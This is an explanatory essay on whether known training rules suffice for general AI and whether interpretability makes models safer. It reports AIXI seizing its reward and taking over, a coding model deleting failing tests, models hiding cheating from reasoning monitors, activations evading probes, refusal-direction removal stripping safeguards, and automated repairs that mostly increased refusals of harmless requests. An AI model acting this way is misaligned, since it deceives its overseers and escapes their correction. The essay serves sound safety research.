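For example, suppose only two programs still fit the agent's experience and it has one cycle left. Under the 10-bit program, pressing the left button earns 1 and the right button nothing. Under the 12-bit program, the right button earns 3 and the left nothing. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so left is worth 0.8 on average and right 0.6, and AIXI presses left. If the longer program were 11 bits, the shorter one would have only twice its weight. Left would then be worth about 0.67 and right 1, so AIXI would press right.

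Hutter argues that an agent would acquire vision, language and logic where they help it collect reward, even though the equation has no terms for them. He compares this with the rule *z* → *z*² + *c*, which generates endlessly detailed fractal pictures. In his view, AIXI could learn anything learnable, probably better than any other agent without built-in assumptions.

The proofs support less than that. One shows that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Jan Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that every possible agent meets this standard when the comparison covers all computable environments. They also showed that an unlucky choice of the computer *U*, which determines how long each program is, can make AIXI avoid exploring so strongly that it never learns. AIXI is therefore good evidence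 that a general agent can have a short definition, but weaker evidence that the agent would be capable under every version of that definition.

AIXI also cannot run on any computer. To find the exact weights, a machine would need to know which programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever without producing it, and no general method can tell them apart. The machine could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when the right output appeared. Its estimate would approach the true value, but nobody could know how close it was.

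In 2003 Hutter therefore described a version called AIXItl, which limits computation time and program length. Before it starts acting, it searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs of at most *l* bits that it can prove never overestimate the reward they will earn. In every cycle it runs each of these programs for *t* steps to get a proposed action and a reward estimate, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that, measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof. The guarantee does not cover programs that act well but lack such a proof.

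AIXItl can run in principle, but each cycle takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 1,000 bits, the length of a 125-character line of text, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰¹. The "(mere) computational questions" to which Hutter says he has reduced AI are the ones that matter to anyone worried about the next few decades.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes an agent that ran on an ordinary workstation. The researchers replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next bit of input from recent bits, and the complete look-ahead with a random sample of possible futures. The agent received no rules for its games. After half a million cycles of experience, and with about four seconds of computation per move, it played nearly perfect tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random. It also came close to the best possible play in a three-card version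 of poker.

The hardest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent could not see the whole maze or the exact positions of the ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them when a power pill had made them harmless. Its score rose both with experience and with the number of futures it sampled. This is cleaner evidence for the value of computation than Deep Blue's history, because the researchers could vary the amount of search without changing the code or the learned model. But the games were small, and an agent that plays Pacman imperfectly is far from generally capable.

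### Why a perfect AIXI might seize its reward

In 2003, Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. He expected AIXI to avoid tampering directly with its own reward signal, just as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering was unlikely to help it survive for long.

He has since become more pessimistic. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an ideal agent can never learn from its rewards that people care about what the reward stands for and not about the reward itself. Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument in an article for The Decoder with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how good the world is. A camera shows the number to an agent, which receives it as its reward.

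At first, two theories fit the agent's experience equally well. Its reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. A rational agent that considers both plausible will test them if it would lose little by doing so. Suppose the box shows 0.3, and the agent puts a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera and receives a reward of 1. This rules out the theory about the box, while the theory about the camera still fits everything that has happened. The agent now has a reason to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever.

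The conclusion about human survival needs further steps. Any energy that people use could instead help protect the camera from threats such as asteroids or people who want to remove the paper, so the agent would compete with people for all of it. If the agent can gain that much power, and if a sufficiently advanced agent would defeat people in such a contest, they would have no energy left to live on. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) had already described an agent that takes over the world, neutralises anyone who might interfere and then gives itself the maximum reward.

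The example depends on the agent planning far ahead to maximise reward, having no strong built-in belief that the box is what counts, and being able to interfere with its own feedback. AIXI meets the first condition by definition, but a neural network trained by reinforcement learning may not. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that this need not produce a network that pursues reward. What such a network pursues depends on the algorithm it has learned, which its makers mostly cannot read. Researchers can read AIXI's goal directly from its equation, and that goal is a reason for concern.

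### The argument from evolution

AIXI shows at most that some impossible amount of computation would be enough. Evolution seems to show that a finite amount was enough at least once. Its procedure is also simple. Organisms copy themselves with small variations, and the variants that leave more descendants become more common. This process produced human brains without anyone understanding intelligence. If people can repeat the process on computers, or improve on it, they should be able to produce something similar.

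*Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* adds an argument from anatomy. Human brains are much like rat brains but far bigger, which suggests that scaling up a basic brain produces human intelligence. The post acknowledges that brains also contain some genetically encoded programs, and says that human motivation and attention are the most likely to need breakthroughs rather than steady progress.

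In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom find a selection effect in the basic argument. Suppose evolution produces intelligent life on one suitable planet in a thousand, or on only one in 10¹⁸, through a series of lucky accidents. If the universe has vastly more suitable planets than that, intelligent beings exist in both cases, and all of them observe that evolution succeeded on their own planet. That observation is equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' rule it should not change anyone's estimate of how hard intelligence is to produce.

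This conclusion depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which philosophers dispute. Under one rule that Shulman and Bostrom consider, a person should think a theory more likely if it implies that more observers exist, which favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily. They also look for evidence that the selection effect distorts less. Crows and octopuses solve complicated problems, and their ancestors separated from ours long before any animal was very clever. Our existence guarantees only that our own lineage became intelligent, so the abilities of these animals suggest that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extreme luck. They do not show how much luck the last step to human intelligence took.

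In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation animals' nervous systems have done. She assumed that all the animals alive at a typical time, most of them tiny creatures such as worms, together did the equivalent of about 10²⁵ arithmetical operations a second. Over roughly a billion years, or a little more than 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to about 10⁴¹ operations. A very large AI data centre, which can do roughly 10²¹ operations a second, would take about three trillion years to do that many.

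Cotra treated this figure as a rough upper limit, because engineers can aim for intelligence directly, while evolution rewarded only reproduction. She also estimated that one person's brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second, does about 10²⁴ operations over some 30 years of growing up, which is within reach of existing computers. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Much of the disagreement about whether people can obtain enough computation is about how much of evolution's work they must repeat.

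The selection effect also applies to the higher figure, which measures the work done on a planet where evolution produced an intelligent species. If most planets with similar animals never produced one, an engineer who copied the process would usually fail after 10⁴¹ operations and have to start again.

Hutter raises a related worry about his own theory in his 2003 article. He suggests that evolution's enormous computation may have stored information in human genes that guides reasoning and that no short program could work out quickly. A simple definition of intelligence could then be correct but useless for building an intelligent system, and engineers would have to copy that information from people.

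### The bitter lesson and scaling laws

People who expect computation to be enough usually cite the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and eventually others overtook them by using search or learning on a much larger scale.

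Deep Blue fits this account only partly. It searched on a huge scale, as Sutton says, but it also used thousands of hand-designed features that its makers considered essential. AlphaZero fits better because it learned to judge chess positions from the rules and its own games, without features supplied by grandmasters.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many different sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that the average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as computation increases, provided that the model and its training data grow suitably. The error is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11 per cent. Halving the error would take about a million times as much.

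An 11 per cent reduction in average error, from 2.0 to 1.78, raises the probability that the model typically gives the right token from about 14 per cent to about 17 per cent. Even an improvement that looks this small requires the model to get many kinds of things right, including grammar, facts and the steps of an argument.

These curves have given good forecasts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI also predicted how well the model would do on a set of programming problems, but wrote that some abilities remained hard to forecast.

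*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli, Danny Hernandez and colleagues, discusses how well versions of GPT-3 added three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Someone who had watched the smaller models fail would have had little reason to expect the largest to do so well.

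Part of this surprise may come from how people score the test. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps disappear under a measure that gives partial credit. Without partial credit, a score can rise sharply while the underlying skill improves steadily. If an answer has five tokens and counts only when all five are right, then as the chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent.

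This explanation helps researchers who already know which ability to measure. It is less useful to someone who wants to know when a model will first be able to break into a bank's network, because completing only some of the steps does not count as a break-in. Researchers can use the scaling law to predict a model's average error, but not which abilities it will gain when that error next falls.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

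Recent tests show how quickly abilities have grown. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026.

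A success rate of one half is far too low for most jobs, so these figures do not mean that a model can replace someone for 16 hours. METR also says that its current tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. This correction is small compared with the rise from minutes to many hours, but it matters more for estimates of the exact pace, which range from a doubling every three months to one about every four months.

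ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to general learning. It puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent, according to a revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard surrounding software that the foundation uses for every company's models.

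On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with different surrounding software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The weights were the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference came from the software, and a score on this test measures the whole system, not just the model. The ARC Prize Foundation also says it is not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

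The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has a top tier of research-level problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had corrected many faulty problems and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43.

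These results make it hard to argue that systems trained by a known rule can do only narrow tasks. None of the three tests shows how much of the growth came from computation, because developers also changed their training methods, data and surrounding software over the same period.

### Cost, algorithms and data

The simplest objection is that the necessary computation is out of reach. This rules out AIXItl and a full rerun of evolution. Scaling language models also takes a lot of computation, because each equal percentage reduction in error multiplies the amount needed by the same factor. Complexity theory suggests that no practical computer could solve some problems, whatever procedure it ran. But the objection applies only to a particular procedure. For example, a minimax search ten moves deep was infeasible without pruning but took less than a second with it.

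Another objection is that people credit computation with what better algorithms achieved. One example comes from the experiments with the AIXI approximation. In one game, the agent sits in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. It can hear the tiger only while sitting, and it has to stand up before it can open a door. The agent earned an average of 3.97 points per cycle with a planner that builds a tree of possible futures, but lost an average of 0.97 with a simpler planner that used the same learned model and the same number of simulated futures.

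*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that better methods halved the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, methods six years newer need about one five-hundredth of the computation. The paper also finds that growth in computation contributed even more to the total improvement than better methods did.

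This counts against the idea that people need only run an old procedure on bigger machines. But it gives little reassurance about danger, because better algorithms reduce the computation people need. Even if a training rule would need a million times more computation than exists, its successors may need less.

Data matter as well as computation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would do better on Earth because it starts with a lot of knowledge about the environment. Hutter likewise admits that a robot with an AIXI brain would start with almost no knowledge of the world and, without a teacher, would run down its battery.

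Language models get much of their knowledge from text that people wrote. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted the error with this formula, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens:

error = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

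DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of about 1.99. DeepMind used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion weights but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it an error of about 1.94, and it did better than Gopher on most tests. Under the formula, a bigger model cannot fully make up for too little text, because the last term stays the same however large *N* becomes.

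Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that developers would use up the public stock of human text sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. A system can also generate its own data, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. This works well where a program can check the result, as in games, mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply to running a company or treating a patient, where results take months and nobody can rerun the case.

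Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong procedure. In September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. He has argued in lectures since 2023 that their errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of taking an answer off course, and no answer recovers, only 0.7 per cent of 500-token answers stay on course. LeCun also thinks text leaves out most of what children and animals learn about the physical world by watching it and acting in it.

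The calculation about errors depends on its assumptions. If the chance of a fatal error is 0.1 per cent per token, 61 per cent of the answers contain no fatal error, and a model that notices and corrects its mistakes does better still. METR's results are hard to reconcile with the stronger version of LeCun's argument, because tasks that take people many hours leave many chances for errors to accumulate. His point about the physical world is harder to dismiss, since none of the three tests requires a robot to clear a table or repair a pipe.

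LeCun disagrees mainly about which procedure will work. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world, largely by observation, and use those predictions to plan. Even if he is right, people would still write the training rule, and the network's weights would still hold most of what it had learned.

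## The view that understanding a trained model makes it safer

A network's weights hold most of what it has learned, so someone who wants to know whether it is dangerous could study them instead of the training rule. People who recommend this accept much of the criticism of the argument from a known procedure. They agree that the same training rule can produce a safe model or a dangerous one, so knowing the rule doesn't help anyone tell them apart. But if two models pass all the same tests and only one would do serious harm in some later situation, their learned algorithms must differ somewhere. A mechanism-level explanation of the learned algorithm could show where, which would be a good reason to raise or lower one's estimate of danger.

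### Why look inside

Luke Muehlhauser set out an early version of this view in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). He wrote that behavioural testing gives some confidence in a system, but that people can check it in more ways if they can inspect it. One way is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Engineers have used it for flight controls, railways and pacemakers. Like the proof about the route planner, it covers cases that nobody has tested.

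Muehlhauser also quoted engineers on the limits of formal verification. They usually verify only the critical parts of a system, and a proof protects only against the hazards the specification's writers had in mind. Neural networks were already especially difficult in 2013, because their behaviour depends on many weights that mean little to an observer.

Amodei argues that many of AI's risks result from this opacity. Deception is his clearest example. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is like asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. The answer may reveal something, but nobody should rely on it. Opacity also keeps the debate about such risks unsettled, because nobody can catch a model in the middle of a deceitful plan. Developers discover jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, only by trying them. Amodei thinks people who could see inside a model might be able to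 block jailbreaks systematically.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated concepts. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. These features often match something a person can name, such as hesitation or music that expresses discontent. Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" activates one for Austin.

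In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI compares interpretability to using a debugger. Programmers often look for a fault by making a program print messages as it runs, but they learn only a little from each message. A debugger lets them see what the program is doing, and they may discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects interpretability to help in the same way with questions that a model's outward behaviour cannot settle, such as whether it is scheming.

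He also argues that understanding stays useful longer than a fix found by luck. Someone who knows why a software repair works has a better idea of which changes would undo it than someone who changed settings until the software worked. This matters because future AI systems will probably differ a lot from today's.

### From detection to a verified repair

Amodei hopes that developers will eventually treat models as doctors treat patients, with a brain scan, a treatment and another scan to see whether it worked. This route from understanding to safety has four steps. For the coding model that deletes the tests its code fails, they might look like this:

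1. Detect the harmful mechanism. Researchers find features that become active whenever the model tampers with tests.
2. Predict when it acts. They work out what activates these features, such as several failed attempts in a row.
3. Repair it. They change the model so that it reports the failure honestly in the same situation.
4. Verify the repair. They look inside again to check that the mechanism is gone, and hasn't merely moved somewhere they cannot see.

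Developers can benefit without completing all four. If they detect a dangerous mechanism, they can decide not to release the model. If they can also predict when the mechanism will be active, they can reduce the risk of harm by keeping the model out of those situations. But they need a verified repair before they can safely use the model in them.

Detection has advanced furthest. In an experiment that Amodei describes, several teams found a flaw that another team had planted in a model, some of them using interpretability tools. Still, the list of known features is far from complete. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

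Prediction requires an explanation that leaves out nothing important. One way to test this is to replace part of a network's activity with what the explanation implies it should be, and see whether the network still performs as well. Gao admits that every existing explanation scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, but he is encouraged by the trend on weaker tests. In 2022, researchers needed over two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, to explain one simple behaviour. Those heads had 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 in total. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it trained to be easy to read.

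A commenter under Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible because, as Lillicrap and Kording also argued, a network stores more detail than a person can grasp. A person who looks up only the details that bear on one question still has to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. This is difficult in practice because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes perform its function instead. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from seeking full explanations towards solving particular safety problems, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

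The timing is also uncertain. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. He said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, but thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

### Does knowing about a harmful plan help to prevent it?

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if researchers look inside a moderately capable system and learn that it is planning to kill everyone, they still won't know how to build a highly capable system that has no such plan. If the company that made the discovery refuses to run its system, he expects a competitor to build a deadly one a couple of years later.

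His expectation about the competitor is the weaker part of this objection. Clear evidence that a working system is planning to kill people could change what other companies and governments do. Amodei thinks people disagree so sharply about these risks partly because they have only theoretical arguments. But such evidence would at best give people more time, and they would still need a way to fix the system.

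Yudkowsky's technical claim is harder to answer. Training rewards outputs, and he says there is no general method for giving a system a chosen inner property or confirming that it has one. He expects fixes made in weaker systems to be local patches that break once a system becomes far more capable and thinks very differently. Gao agrees that many existing safety methods will eventually break, but he thinks people who know why a fix works may get a warning before it fails. The warning is useful only if they have something better to try or are willing to stop.

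### Editing a model's internal activity

Researchers can already change a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity, a method called steering. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

Steering does not require a dictionary of features. The activity of one layer is a list of numbers, *h*. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests, average them again over many harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction *v*. They can then remove that direction from the model's activity:

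*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The edit deletes everything the model represented along *v*, including anything unrelated to the researchers' purpose.

Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They tested 13 openly available chat models and found one direction in each that largely controlled whether it refused a request. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence that people can find and control an important part of a learned algorithm. The finding also gave anyone who can edit a model's weights a way to remove its safeguards with little compute.

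Other experiments have revealed side effects. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Esin Durmus, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic adjusted features related to social bias. Moderate changes left the model's general abilities mostly intact, but larger ones damaged them. Some changes also had effects that one would not expect from the features' labels. For instance, strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias also increased the model's age bias.

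Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied a more practical repair in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They trained models on data that made them more malicious, more flattering or more likely to invent facts. Steering the finished models away from these traits reduced the traits but also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Steering towards the bad trait during training lowered the scores less. The steering already supplied the trait, so training did less to build it into the weights. The researchers switched the steering off after training.

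An edit can succeed even when researchers are wrong about how the model works. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues, tested a standard method for identifying the layers where a fact seems to be stored. Knowing those layers barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the explanation behind it is correct. This undermines Gao's argument when a repair has passed only a behavioural test, because the researchers who made it may be wrong about why it works.

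### Repairs found by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the largest recent set of repairs. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in small, openly available models.

Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It could also see what the other agents had tried. Each score measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which is zero if any one score is zero.

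The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the best method closed 82 per cent of the gap. Anthropic gives 85 per cent in its own summary and says the agents achieved this "through iterative testing".

That description is mostly right. Across the ten problems, the agents produced 1,601 methods, and the researchers chose the winners by score. About a quarter of the methods used steering. The most common approach was ordinary training on examples of good answers, which didn't require anyone to read the target model's learned algorithm.

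Interpretability did contribute some of the ideas behind these methods. The methods against jailbreaks combined ordinary safety training with edits to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found. The winning method against deception trained only a model's attention layers, because earlier research suggested that factual knowledge is mostly stored elsewhere. But the researchers selected this method for its scores, so its success does not confirm the reasoning behind it.

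The best evidence that steering helped comes from one problem, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. When the agents could use any method, the best one closed 26.4 per cent of the gap. It steered a copy of the model away from agreeing and then trained the original to imitate the copy. When Chen and colleagues banned steering and several other techniques but still let the model learn from an unsteered copy, the best result was 18.7 per cent. Ordinary training on examples alone closed between 4.5 and 6 per cent. They ran each version only once, so the exact differences may be partly luck, and the loss of steering may not explain the whole drop from 26.4 to 18.7 per cent.

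One of the human proposals in the paper trains a model only on its own written answers, but the experiment it cites as support used internal activity more directly. A small Google model can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then abandon the answer when a user offers it a tip to say something else. Alex Irpan, Alexander Matt Turner and colleagues tested resistance to this kind of pressure in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). When they copied the model's internal activity on a neutral version of a question into its processing of the pressured version, its resistance rose from 49 to 86 per cent. This suggests the model still had the right answer available under pressure. The edit needs a neutral version of every question, though. Training the model to give the same answers under pressure as it gave to neutral questions raised its resistance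 to only about 62 per cent.

The automated repairs also made the models worse at following detailed instructions on all ten problems, and on five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers rejected a method only if the damage to an ability was statistically significant, and their tests had so few questions that they could miss a drop of more than 10 points. In a larger experiment on a model with 32 billion weights, the agents found much bigger safety improvements, but mostly by making the model refuse harmless requests more often. Of the 73 methods rejected in that experiment, 69 had this fault.

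These results partly answer Yudkowsky, since repairs developed on one model still worked on a larger one. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on that data brought the early version's safety score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the model that Anthropic released. But Yudkowsky has in mind a model so much more capable that its reasoning would be alien to its makers, and none of the larger models was that capable. People also already knew how to measure the problems. The title of the paper's blog version says that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, but the later title omits that word and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

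### Why training against a detector can spoil it

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains why it is risky to train a model until a detector of harmful plans finds none, even if the detector is good. He writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Training can reduce the number of detections either by giving the model fewer harmful plans or by making it represent them in a way that the detector misses.

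Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If a model with a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous raises no alarm, that chance falls to about 3 per cent by Bayes' rule. Now suppose developers train against the detector until 95 per cent of dangerous models and 99 per cent of safe ones raise no alarm. The absence of an alarm then lowers the chance only from 20 per cent to about 19 per cent. The training may have made some models safer, but developers can no longer use the detector to tell which ones.

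Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI observed a similar effect in the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), they describe a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote that it intended to. They had another model read this reasoning and penalised the first model for thoughts about cheating. After enough of this training, the first model still cheated often but stopped revealing its intention.

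Internal activity can also mislead a detector. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Luke Bailey, Alex Serrano and colleagues searched for harmful requests that produced innocent-looking activity inside a model. They could often reduce the detection rate to zero for probes that had caught every harmful request, while the model still complied about 90 per cent of the time. This shows that a network can carry out the same harmful task with activity that a probe does not detect, although the researchers were attacking the probes deliberately, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training would have this effect.

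Developers can protect the last step, verification, by keeping some detectors out of training. Chen and colleagues did something similar with behavioural tests in their main experiments, checking the winning methods in simulated conversations that had not been used to choose them. The protection weakens if developers keep trying new repairs until one happens to pass the reserved check.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a further danger of handing such work to AI. Researchers who know they have failed to find a repair can hold the model back, but they may confidently release a dangerous model if their work contains a serious error that neither people nor AI agents notice. This can happen even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the research.

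### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), by Roger Grosse, outlines one based on interpretability. It concerns a hypothetical model that may be able to cause a catastrophe and sabotage the tests meant to prevent one. Grosse imagines all the evidence in the sketch to work out what developers would need.

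Developers would have to show that the model cannot carry out sabotage without activating features they monitor, and that it cannot behave well in tests and badly in real use without being caught.

To monitor the model, the developers would build a dictionary of features for every layer and look for those related to deception, secret aims and harmful plans. Some features, such as the one for deception, might often be active for innocent reasons, so the developers would only record their activity. But if a feature for the intention to carry out a harmful plan became active, the system would end the session. If this happened more than a handful of times, the developers would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

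This requires an extremely low rate of false alarms. If a model handles 10 million sessions a day and one harmless session in a million activates such a feature, the developers will get ten false alarms a day. Grosse recognizes this difficulty. A feature for harmful plans might well activate when a model writes about a fictional villain.

To find out whether the model behaves differently in tests, the developers would run two versions of a test. They would tell the model in one version that it was being tested, and in the other that it was talking to a real person without supervision. They would also strengthen features linked to treating a statement as true, so that the model believed what they told it. If it behaved equally well in both versions, they would have evidence that it was not behaving well only because it thought it was being tested. Grosse warns that strengthening features in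 this way, called steering, may produce activity so unusual that the model notices something is wrong.

The developers would then need to test the method itself. Grosse suggests that they build three models with different kinds of harmful behaviour. The monitored features should become active whenever one of these models misbehaves, and switching the features off should stop the misbehaviour. In a further test, one team would build a treacherous model and another would try to catch it without knowing how it had been trained.

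Three successes would be fairly weak evidence. A method that missed 30 per cent of the kinds of treacherous model would still catch all three in a random selection about a third of the time. Developers can also build only the kinds they have thought of, so their selection would not be random, and a real model might become dangerous in some other way.

The hardest requirement is showing that the dictionary has no important gaps. Grosse proposes measuring the smallest number of training examples that can give a model a hidden harmful behaviour, then building the dictionary from enough data to capture any feature that so few examples could create. He admits that this might take an impractical amount of data. His sketch also requires that developers not use the monitored features in training, for the reason Yudkowsky gives. Grosse concludes that none of his three sketches fully succeeds.

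Anthropic later acknowledged on its Alignment Science blog that it had published such sketches but had never prepared a complete case of this kind. Its first serious attempt was a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced 60 pages on nine ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe. He found that working with real uses of a model exposed problems that hypothetical exercises had missed.

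### Does understanding also make systems more capable?

Researchers have sometimes used their understanding of a learned algorithm to build a more capable one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, a mechanism that lets language models repeat earlier patterns. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the latest word is "Ms", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a task based on this mechanism to find out what a rival type of network lacked. They designed a layer to supply it, and a small network that combined this layer with two ordinary attention layers predicted text better than a standard network of the same size.

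Guangxuan Xiao, Yuandong Tian and colleagues give another example in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They noticed that language models direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. Keeping these tokens in memory let existing models process up to 4 million tokens without breaking down.

Interpretability may also lead people to use AI in more places. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially where customers need explanations. Some laws require lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which prevents them from using opaque models. He counts wider use as a benefit, but it also gives a faulty model more opportunities to do harm.

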